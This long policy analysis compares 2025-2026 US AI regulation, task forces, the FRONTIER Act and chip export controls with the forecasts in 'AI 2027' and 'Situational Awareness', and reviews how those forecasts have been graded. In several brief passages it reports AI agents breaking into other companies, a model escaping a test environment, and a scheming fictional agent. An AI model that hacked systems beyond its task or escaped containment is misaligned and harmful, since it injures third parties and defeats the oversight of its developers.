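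A task force cannot impose a legal duty on private companies just by saying they "must" do something. The fastest way to create one would probably be through the Defense Production Act's power to collect information, which Biden used for his 2024 survey of developers, as long as Congress keeps the act in force. Trump could also ask Congress for a statute, or leave the demand as it is and rely on companies to comply because they remember that Commerce forced Anthropic to withdraw a model in June.

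### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November, based on a memorandum of 13 October. It includes representatives of the FBI and the department's National Security Division. According to National Law Review, the task force coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommends enforcement priorities and writes guidance on prosecutions and corporate compliance. It is also the department's main contact for Clayton's group.

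The memorandum is mostly about people who misuse AI, such as foreign agents, international criminal groups and fraudsters. A developer whose agent breaks into a company by accident does not fit that description well. The developer could still fall under another of the memorandum's categories, "corporate actors" engaged in "unlawful conduct". But the main federal hacking law requires intentional access, and prosecutors would have trouble proving that OpenAI intended its agents to attack Hugging Face. Two bills in Congress would let victims sue the developers or operators of agents that hack them, which suggests that some lawmakers find existing law inadequate.

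When the task force asks, Justice Department offices should notify it before they open an AI investigation, bring charges or settle. It does not appear to have a veto, but National Law Review's contributors expect the extra step to delay investigators and give company lawyers another place to make their case. The task force also takes over the work of the group the department created in January to sue states over their AI laws, so it now coordinates both those lawsuits and cases against AI crime.

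### Congress and the state laws

Neither Trump's accord nor his task forces settled who should write binding rules. The administration had been trying for a year to keep the states from writing them. In February the White House told a Utah senator it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had passed a Utah House committee without dissent but then died in the state Senate. Its author, Doug Fiefia, beat a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

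On 20 March the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" to replace conflicting state rules. On 1 July the FTC voted to seek comments on a policy statement arguing that federal law already overrides state AI laws where the two conflict. The statement used Colorado's AI Act as an example, although Colorado had replaced that act with a milder one in May. The Electronic Privacy Information Center responded that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the administration's main attempts at preemption in the past year was a statute.

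#### From a three-year freeze to the FRONTIER Act

A June 2026 discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the preemption clause a "generational mistake". Within two weeks 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter against it.

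On 23 July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the general threshold in Biden's 2023 order. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the duties include independent audits, incident reports and risk-management plans, and grow with the size of the developer. Section 9(b) would bar states from adding "new substantive obligations" for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their rules on protecting minors and on companies that merely use AI.

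The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order suspending a developer's work on a model, or the model's release or internal use, if that activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). No federal official has this power today. Internal use matters because a developer can run a dangerous agent without releasing it, as OpenBrain does with Agent-4 in *AI 2027*.

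#### The November redraft

After the midterms, in an outline dated 19 November, Trahan changed the preemption clause to what she calls "floor preemption", which would override only state laws that are less protective than the federal one. She had not released the full text by 29 November. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

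On 18 November, California Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations for mandatory independent testing and for state powers to order emergency shutdowns and cap recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The testing rules would probably have conflicted with the July version of Section 9(b). Under Trahan's redraft, California could keep them if a court agreed that they were more protective.

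Industry groups object that a federal floor leaves companies with different rules in different states. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that full preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the association supplied the assumptions itself. The association's stronger argument is that states may define AI products differently, and a small company can't easily afford lawyers to work out which definitions apply to it.

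### What the midterms changed

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and will control both from January 2027. They also reached 30 governorships, and some states may act faster than Congress.

AI was a real issue in the midterm campaign, mostly because of data centres. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures restricting data centres. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that well-funded pro-industry groups struggled to turn their spending into victories.

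In its wider analysis, CBS News (2026) attributes the Democratic victory mainly to the economy and to Trump. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities, including among Republicans, opposed a data centre in their own community, but that other issues mattered more to voters. Someone can also oppose a data centre on environmental grounds and have no opinion about whether Commerce should be able to suspend a training run, so the result does not show support for frontier AI regulation.

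#### What divided government allows

Trump can still veto any bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to reach a final vote, four more than the Democrats have. If Obernolte leaves the FRONTIER Act, its sponsors lose the Republican best placed to find those votes.

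The new majorities can investigate without the president's consent. Their oversight plans include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. Committees can subpoena executives and documents, and may learn details of the summer's incidents that neither the companies nor the Force has published. Senator Ed Markey predicted a very large number of subpoenas in an online reply to someone who wanted televised trials of technology executives.

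It is less clear who will run these investigations. Incoming House Speaker Hakeem Jeffries has not ruled out a special AI panel, but some future committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has no subpoena power of its own. Its founders want it to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions, drawing on members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies.

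Congress can also attach conditions to laws the president needs, such as annual spending bills, and it may use this year's defence bill to tighten rules on chip exports. A comprehensive AI law looks much harder to pass. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel on 1 December at which Fiefia, Matt Schruers of the industry association and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center disagreed about preemption. Fiefia and Butler did not expect a comprehensive law within a year, and Schruers doubted that whatever passed would be comprehensive.

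### For and against leaving it to the companies

The administration argues that Chinese developers might catch up if American developers stopped to satisfy regulators. Trump created the Force to ensure that America "continues to lead the World", and Clayton wants companies to keep the government informed at every step without the government holding them back. An accord can also start sooner than a law. Six rival companies accepted this one together, while the House sponsors were still rewriting their bill four months after introducing it.

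Some uncertainty about the right rules is also genuine. Schruers pointed out that lawmakers have not yet defined what an AI audit would measure. A statute that set those measures in 2026 might require the wrong tests by 2028.

These arguments are reasonable against licensing or long delays, but much weaker against mandatory incident reporting. A developer that must tell officials within days that its agent broke into another company loses almost no time in competing with China, and officials can't fix a weakness they don't know about. Clayton seems to accept this, since he is considering the requirement.

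Critics see the accord as self-regulation. The companies that failed to contain their agents now choose who examines their controls, and Fiefia warned of a conflict of interest when a company picks and pays its own auditor. Senator Mark Warner, who may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee next year, had proposed in July that NIST lead a process for testing and verifying models. Newsom's office presented California's plan as a response to a federal government that leaves AI companies "to police themselves". GovAI says the investigation of the Hugging Face attack was voluntary and limited in scope, and left important questions open.

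Aschenbrenner's point about competition between labs applies to the accord too. Voluntary promises help only if every serious competitor keeps them, and a company cannot reliably tell whether its rivals do.

This helps explain why developers came to ask for more federal authority over their own work than the president wanted to use. In 2023, by contrast, Biden imposed reporting rules on developers that had offered only promises. In September 2026 OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules and Amodei asked the industry to slow down, but a Republican president gave them a voluntary accord. The developers' motives may be mixed, since one federal standard could free them from stricter state laws, and large companies can bear compliance costs that would put a small one out of business.

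*AI 2027* was right that the president would turn down a request for regulation, but in the scenario the request comes from OpenBrain's trailing rivals, whereas the actual request came from leading developers.

### Did an alarming event bring federal control?

Both scenarios assume that a shock can move the federal government from watching AI to controlling it. Aschenbrenner suggests that one such shock could be an AI hacking critical systems on its own. In *AI 2027*, the public outcry over Agent-4 leads to the joint oversight committee.

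The table compares that committee with what the White House set up in autumn 2026.

| | Joint committee in *AI 2027* | White House accord | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | One, OpenBrain | Six signatories | No fixed list |
| Who oversees | Company leaders and federal officials | Each company's own board committee | Federal officials |
| Basis | An amended defence contract | A voluntary promise | The president's instruction |
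| Power over a model | Can stop its use | Leaves the decision to each company | Can only advise the president |

The real arrangement is broader than the one in the story. It covers several competitors at once, which avoids the danger of a handful of officials and executives sharing control of a single superintelligence. It is also much weaker, and no official has a vote inside any of the companies. OpenAI's pauses in August and September were its own decisions. Nearly five months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, the incidents had led to investigations, promises and advisory bodies, but no new binding federal rule for developers.

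The administration had moved much faster in June, when it forced Fable 5 offline within days of its launch. It took no comparable action after the agents' actual break-ins, probably partly for legal reasons. Export law lets Commerce decide who may receive a product, but officials have no equally convenient law for a model that a developer is still testing on its own computers. The FRONTIER Act would give them that power through an emergency order.

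Washington reacted to an AI accident a year before the committee in *AI 2027* is formed. This is weaker evidence against the scenario than the dates alone suggest, because the agents of summer 2026 were far less capable than Agent-4 and the known harm was modest. No one died, and none of the federal sites is known to have been compromised. Officials in *AI 2027* also respond to the earlier, smaller alarms with briefings and contract terms.

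The assumption that a catastrophe or clear evidence of a scheming superhuman system would bring federal control therefore remains untested. The record is evidence against the more common assumption that the first serious accident would be enough. In this case, officials knew about the accident, the public was already hostile to AI, and two leading developers wanted the industry to change course, but the president still chose a voluntary accord.

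Clayton's recommendations could change this in February. If Trump made incident reporting mandatory, that would be a modest intervention, closer to the duty he revoked in January 2025 than to a seat on OpenBrain's committee.

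## Chip exports and dealings with China, 2025 to 2026

Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of specialised chips. American companies design most of the best ones, so export policy is the US government's most direct influence on how far China lags in AI. Both scenarios assume that officials guard the American lead and grow more hostile to Beijing as AI improves. *AI 2027* gives China about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, from smuggled, older and Chinese-made chips, and has the White House tighten export controls in August 2027. If the United States sold China large numbers of good chips instead, the Chinese project would be closer behind OpenBrain, and American officials could not slow development for as long before China caught up.

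### The diffusion rule

Biden's officials had restricted chip sales to China since October 2022. On 13 January 2025, a week before he left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to the whole world with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) describes its three tiers:

- The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely.
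- Most other countries, including Israel, Singapore and some members of NATO, could buy them up to a limit.
- China, Russia and about 20 other countries remained cut off.

A company's tier depended on where its ultimate parent was based, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Japan still counted as Chinese.

The bureau set the limits in "total processing performance" (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of roughly 15,800. Each middle-tier country could receive 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A single cluster would have needed twice that many to reach the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Data centre companies that met strict security requirements could get separate allowances.

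The rule also imposed the first export control on model weights. It covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, except those less powerful than the best openly published model. An American or allied company could store covered weights in most foreign countries only if the data centre met the bureau's security standards. The bureau claimed authority over weights trained anywhere on controlled chips, though Gibson Dunn doubted that it could enforce this. Because the control applied only to exports, it would not have required developers to protect weights on their domestic servers, where the spies in *AI 2027* steal them.

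Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule because it would have stifled American innovation, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) reports that Kessler, the bureau's head, told his staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The replacement took eighteen months, and until then the old rule remained in the regulations but companies did not have to follow it.

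### From the H20 to the H200

A month earlier, in April 2025, the administration had moved in the opposite direction by requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 to China, which stopped the sales. Nvidia had designed the H20 as a weaker chip to stay within the earlier limits on sales to China. *U.S. Tightens Grip on AI Chips* describes it as an order of magnitude slower than the company's H200.

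In August Trump reversed this decision and let Nvidia and AMD sell the two chips in China if they gave the US government 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia reported hardly any sales of it that autumn. The arrangement mattered more as a precedent than for its effect on sales, because it made a national security restriction negotiable.

Trump went much further in December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second-best AI chip, to approved Chinese customers and that the government would collect 25%. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for considering an export licence, so Trump imposed a 25% import tariff instead. The chips are made in Taiwan, so to make the tariff apply, his officials required every shipment to pass through an American laboratory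 for testing on its way to China.

The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes the legality of this arrangement as debatable. The tariff law lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security, but these chips might be entering the country only because the government requires the test. Trump's proclamation also exempts most chips that stay in the country, which makes the tariff look like an export fee. A court may never settle the matter, because the companies paying the tariff could lose their licences if they won and so have little reason to sue.

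#### The terms of sale

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the licensing half of the deal into effect on 15 January 2026. Officials had previously reviewed applications for such chips with a "presumption of denial", which in practice meant refusing them. They would now consider each application on its merits if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and moved less than 6,500 gigabytes per second to and from its memory. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so officials apparently set the limit just above the chips they wanted companies to sell. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are well over the limit.

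An exporter also had to certify that:

- its total shipments of the chip to China would not exceed half of what it had shipped to customers in the United States;
- the sale would not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers needed;
- the Chinese buyer would screen anyone who used the chips remotely.

In *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) calculated how many chips the first condition allowed China to buy. They estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85% of them in the United States, so China could buy up to 850,000. With AMD's chips, the total was equivalent to about 890,000 H200s. That was more than twice their estimate of China's own production in 2026, and nearly as much computing power as OpenAI had worldwide at the end of 2025.

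They thought the other conditions were almost impossible to enforce. Factories that make advanced chips already had more orders than they could fill, so any sale to China would probably take capacity from another customer. A Chinese buyer could also pass the chips on. Huawei, which the United States has blacklisted, had probably used another company as a front to obtain nearly three million chip components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

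### Approvals and deliveries

For most of 2026, outsiders did not know how many chips Commerce was approving. On 19 November, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 act to publish the licensing records. According to *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026), companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and Commerce had approved 879,868. None of them had shipped as of 11 May.

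The list of buyers caused much of the anger in Congress. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports approved sales of 150,000 chips to Tencent, 75,000 to Alibaba, 43,000 to Baidu and 4,000 to the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military, and they account for 31% of the approved chips. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), the Commerce Department replied that its January rule had added significant security requirements.

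Some of the approvals may never have been usable. Mathur's breakdown includes roughly 225,000 AMD chips for ByteDance, Tencent and the ride-hailing company Didi. But Egan and Sanders estimated that all the MI325Xs AMD had ever sold had the combined computing power of only 97,000 H200s. Unless that estimate is far too low, AMD could not have shipped 225,000 chips to China without breaking the 50% limit.

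Deliveries had begun by July. Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters that Kessler told Mast's committee that month that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". Nvidia has since said that it stopped shipping them. The final number is not public, but this evidence suggests that China received a tiny fraction of what the United States had permitted.

Chinese policy is part of the explanation. Egan and Sanders note that in January Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country, while the government told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. Anyone who looked only at American policy would therefore greatly overestimate the growth in China's computing power.

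### For and against selling

The administration has argued that the chips sold to China are generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). Supporters of the sales say that Chinese developers who rely on American chips and software will find it hard to switch, and that the revenue helps American companies stay ahead. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that a ban gives Huawei a protected home market in which to improve its products. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against restrictions.

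The argument is serious because Huawei could eventually export chips to countries that now buy American ones, but China's behaviour weakens it. When the United States was willing to sell H200s, the Chinese government protected Huawei by discouraging purchases, and it has made technological self-reliance official policy. A country that buys foreign chips only until its own are ready is unlikely to become dependent on them. The financial benefit has also been disappointing, since Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China.

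Opponents of the sales argue that they would reduce America's lead over China. Chinese AI companies say a shortage of chips is their main bottleneck. The H200 is old by American standards but much better than what they can buy at home, and a developer with enough older chips can still train a frontier model. Egan and Sanders concede that America's lead would keep growing if its computing power continued to triple every year and exports to China stayed fixed. They worry more that the H200 sales would lead to Blackwell sales.

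On balance, the case against large chip sales is stronger if, as the scenarios assume, a few months' lead could be decisive. If AI progress is slower, the commercial argument for selling becomes stronger, because Huawei would have time to catch up and the United States would have given up a big market for a temporary advantage.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them in other countries. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) banned exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but the wording did not clearly cover a Malaysian data centre that kept the chips and sold computing time to Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The diffusion rule would have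 closed this route, but it was withdrawn.

The bureau moved to close it with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or the other restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts 12 million TPP at about 750 H100s. At 40% of their maximum speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to complete 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold is far below what a frontier developer needs.

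Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among linked sites, because the rule counts those sites together. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-based companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The licence requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems, which choose the products and videos people see online.

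Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule also formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights. The administration has therefore tightened access to the chips while removing the only standing export control category for the models trained on them. It can still send a letter to a single company, as it did to Anthropic in June.

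The new rule has two weaknesses, one of them political. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), oddly attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the administration was divided over whether to issue the rule.

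The other is legal, because the bureau's past advice on cloud services, which cast doubt on the June curbs, also counts against this rule. The bureau had supported the bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked authority over such access. It now maintains that renting restricted chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. A data centre operator that relied on the earlier advice would have a good argument in court.

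### Congress takes a harder line

Many members of Congress had wanted tighter controls throughout. In 2025 they tried to use the annual defence bill to give American buyers first claim on advanced chips, but Nvidia lobbied against the measure with White House support and negotiators dropped it. On 21 January 2026, a week after the H200 rule appeared, Mast's committee voted 42 to 2 for his AI Overwatch Act despite White House opposition, Roll Call (2026) reported. That version would have let Congress block individual chip sales, much as it can with arms sales.

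The bill stalled until the autumn, when evidence that restricted chips were reaching China became harder to dismiss. Lau and colleagues describe allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and large Nvidia customer, had helped supply them. They also cite a New York Times report that US intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive a Chinese intelligence asset. Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on 23 November. On 1 December Huang admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China, but said Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

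Party leaders then agreed to attach three measures to the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent they needed, agreed on 3 December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

| Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad |
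| Chip Security Act | Tells Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Further restricts sales of chipmaking machines to China, first through talks with allies and then, if necessary, by applying American rules to foreign companies |

Eastland reports that the first ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe an updated draft that would make it permanent. As of 4 December negotiators had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law.

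Trump and Congress disagree less about chip exports than the committee vote suggests. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, and the ban as Eastland describes it would still allow H200 licences. They disagree more about who decides. Under current law Trump can change his mind before his next meeting with China's president, Xi Jinping, but if the ban passes, he will need Congress to change it.

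### An agreement to talk about AI

Trump was also negotiating with Xi about AI itself. After the two met in September 2026, the US government announced on 25 September a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to the US, both governments had agreed to that term. China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. China said only that it valued the US's use of the other name.

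The difference is small but probably deliberate, since Trump made "super intelligence" an official US term four days after the announcement. The incident channel could be useful even if the dialogue achieves nothing. If an AI agent escaped from an American company's test and broke into a Chinese network, it could look like a state attack, and officials would need a quick way to explain it. Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what either country may build.

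In *AI 2027*, American diplomats only begin to consider an arms control treaty in August 2027. The real US and Chinese governments agreed to talk almost a year earlier, when AI was much less capable than in the scenario. Agreeing to talk is still far less than the slowdown agreed in *AI 2040*.

### Did the United States steadily escalate?

AI improved quickly between May 2025 and May 2026, but the Trump administration loosened chip controls for most of that year. It dropped a worldwide control, sold access to the H20 and approved the export of nearly 880,000 better chips. This does not fit the assumption that each advance in AI brings tighter controls. Neither scenario gives much attention to a president who treats chips as something to trade.

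Congress has been closer to what the scenarios assumed. Large majorities in both parties favoured restrictions before the autumn's revelations, and the measures in the defence bill are the kind of tightening the scenarios expect. Kokotajlo and Lifland may have underestimated how much pressure on China would come from Congress.

Chip deliveries to China departed less from the scenarios' assumptions than the approvals suggest. *AI 2027* already allows China some older and smuggled chips, and a small number of H200s is consistent with that. Rented chips are a bigger uncertainty, because Chinese developers had legal or at least tolerated access to them for most of the period, and nobody has published a reliable total. Without one, it is hard to say whether American policy preserved the lead in computing power that the scenarios assume.

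The administration turned towards restriction in November, apparently more because of reports of smuggling and espionage than because of any new AI capability. Aschenbrenner had guessed that the discovery of Chinese spies would help change minds in Washington, although he was thinking of stolen AI secrets, not diverted chips. The administration still kept negotiating with China, and Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the remote-access rule took effect.

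## How the government predictions have been graded

By December 2026 several people had published comparisons of *AI 2027* with actual events. These comparisons mostly cover technology and usually give federal policy only a few sentences. They still help in judging the scenario's government predictions, because some estimate how fast AI is progressing relative to the scenario. Readers can use that estimate to work out when real AI should reach the level at which the scenario placed a federal action.

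### The scenario's authors grade themselves

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, published its first scorecard, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each quantitative prediction, the group estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, it put progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. It thought that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

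The 65% figure depends partly on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged within each category first to keep that one from dominating, and got between 58% and 66%. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The grade on a single measure can vary widely depending on which version of the forecast is used. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks they can complete. Progress on that measure ran at 104% of the pace in a typical version of AI 2027's April 2025 forecasting model, but at only 66% of the pace in the originally shared graph, which contained an error.

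The only claim *AI 2027* makes about the American government in its account of late 2025 is that OpenBrain reassures officials that its new model will refuse malicious requests. The AI Futures Project quoted this sentence and commented on the claims about hacking and biological weapons just before it, but did not grade the reassurance.

This prediction could have been graded, though not as simply right or wrong. On a generous reading it was right, because OpenAI and Anthropic did talk to the government about their safeguards in 2025. But CAISI also tested those safeguards, whereas no official in the scenario checks what OpenBrain says. A strict grader would therefore call the prediction half right and add that officials knew more than the scenario assumed.

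A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that nobody can grade a claim that a model is "aligned" until something goes badly wrong. This is a good objection to grading predictions about the model's behaviour, but it applies less to predictions about the government, because outsiders can often find out whether a company briefed officials and whether the officials ran their own tests.

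#### A faster pace in August

In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of actual progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace, and used 75% in its own calculations. It also graded *AI 2027*'s prediction that China's government would gather the country's AI projects around one company in mid-2026. The group called this section of the scenario "more of a miss", because outsiders would probably have heard about such a merger by August.

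Another doubtful prediction was that OpenBrain could protect itself against professional criminal hackers and disgruntled employees by that point in the story. The group thought Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached that level, because neither was yet secure against its own AI agents. It acknowledged that the companies might do better if judged only on protecting model weights.

In its August update, the group also clarified that its forecasts now describe how soon AI would reach each milestone if companies went as fast as technically possible and no government slowed them down. The group admitted that its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays, but that it "hadn't thought much about this" in practice. The forecasts therefore can't show how much delay the group expects from Washington.

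One reader of the update asked the AI Futures Project for a companion group that would track governance and policy in the same way, which the project doesn't provide. The reader called this "half the battle".

Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their own predictions, so they have an obvious interest in a good grade. They did publish unfavorable results, including a very low score for their prediction of how much AI speeds up AI research. For policy, the larger problem is that they mostly graded what they could count, and their predictions about the federal government contain few numbers.

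### What outside graders found

Forecasters at the company FutureSearch were the most cautious contributors to the timeline forecast published with *AI 2027*. They did not expect superhuman coders until 2032, partly because they thought government intervention would slow progress. A year later, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) conceded that many specific predictions, including some about the US government, now looked "scarily close to our reality". This assessment is more persuasive than the same praise would be from the scenario's authors.

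The review is a personal essay, not a systematic scorecard. Its author says it is hard to measure how many details of a story were right, and instead compares passages from *AI 2027* with news reports. The essay sets the Pentagon's contract with OpenBrain beside Anthropic's $200 million agreement of July 2025, the sidelining of "AI safety sympathizers" at OpenBrain beside the designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and the plan to use the Defense Production Act beside Hegseth's threat to use it.

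The contract is a fair match, though FutureSearch places the passage in early 2026 of the scenario instead of late 2026. The other two matches are weaker. In the scenario, OpenBrain's sympathisers lose their jobs or their access because officials fear leaks, whereas the Pentagon penalised a whole company after a dispute over contract terms. FutureSearch writes that the Pentagon threatened "exactly that" use of the act, but Hegseth's threat has little in common with the plan to help OpenBrain beyond involving the same statute.

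After the review, FutureSearch moved its forecast for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031. It still thought friction with the government was real but doubted it would slow development much. Later events support that doubt, since the strongest federal action against a frontier model in 2026 kept Fable 5 offline for 19 days.

#### The tracker of 53 predictions

*AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, posted on LessWrong in April 2026, is a more systematic attempt. It follows 53 predictions, each with its own page of evidence for and against. Its author works on AI projects in Hamburg and has no connection to the scenario's authors, but wants to create "a sense of urgency" about safety. AI agents gather the evidence every week, and the author approves each change of status.

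| Status in April 2026 | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

By the author's headline count, 27 of the 53 predictions (51%) were confirmed, ahead or on track. The share rises to 61% without the nine that nobody could test yet, and to 87% if the "emerging" ones are also left out. All three figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one could get a very different view of the scenario.

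The tracker's main finding is that risks arrived before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. Most capability predictions were running late, while those on safety, security and governance were doing better, and the predicted developments in relations between the Pentagon and the labs came early. Of these scorecards, the tracker comes closest to an overall judgment of the government storyline. It isn't fully independent, because its author uses the AI Futures Project's grading as a reference point and cites FutureSearch's review, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it looks.

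#### One event, two verdicts

Grades for Anthropic's Mythos differ because the graders compared it with different passages of *AI 2027*. FutureSearch compared it with Agent-1, which the scenario describes as good at hacking in late 2025. That would make Mythos about four months late. The tracker compared it with Agent-2, from early 2027, and concluded that Mythos was about a year early.

The tracker's choice is better because Mythos is much closer to Agent-2 in hacking skill. FutureSearch is right that Mythos picked up that skill as a side effect of learning to code, as Agent-1 does. But FutureSearch also compared Mythos with Agent-2 when it discussed the model's escape from a test environment, and judged that Mythos could not yet survive and copy itself on its own.

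Graders also disagreed about the scenario's easier predictions, those for 2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that reality was only about a month behind the scenario, with every prediction for August 2025 essentially fulfilled by the end of September. The AI Futures Project was harsher about its own prediction for SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether AI can fix real software problems. It had predicted a score of 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model at that point scored 74.5%, and the record had reached only 81% by the end of the year.

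#### Grading The Project

People who graded *Situational Awareness* in 2026 had less to grade because Aschenbrenner gave his government project, The Project, until the end of 2028. Two of them relied heavily on Claude for research, although its developer, Anthropic, is part of the industry they were assessing. One listed The Project as open because national security agencies were becoming more involved, but no such project existed and the deadline had not passed. This grader disclosed running a website devoted to the scorecard.

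Dubach treats the merger of the labs as a political prescription rather than a forecast. If no project exists at the start of 2029, that would be a failed prediction under the first approach, but advice the government didn't take under Dubach's.

### Converting the scenario's dates

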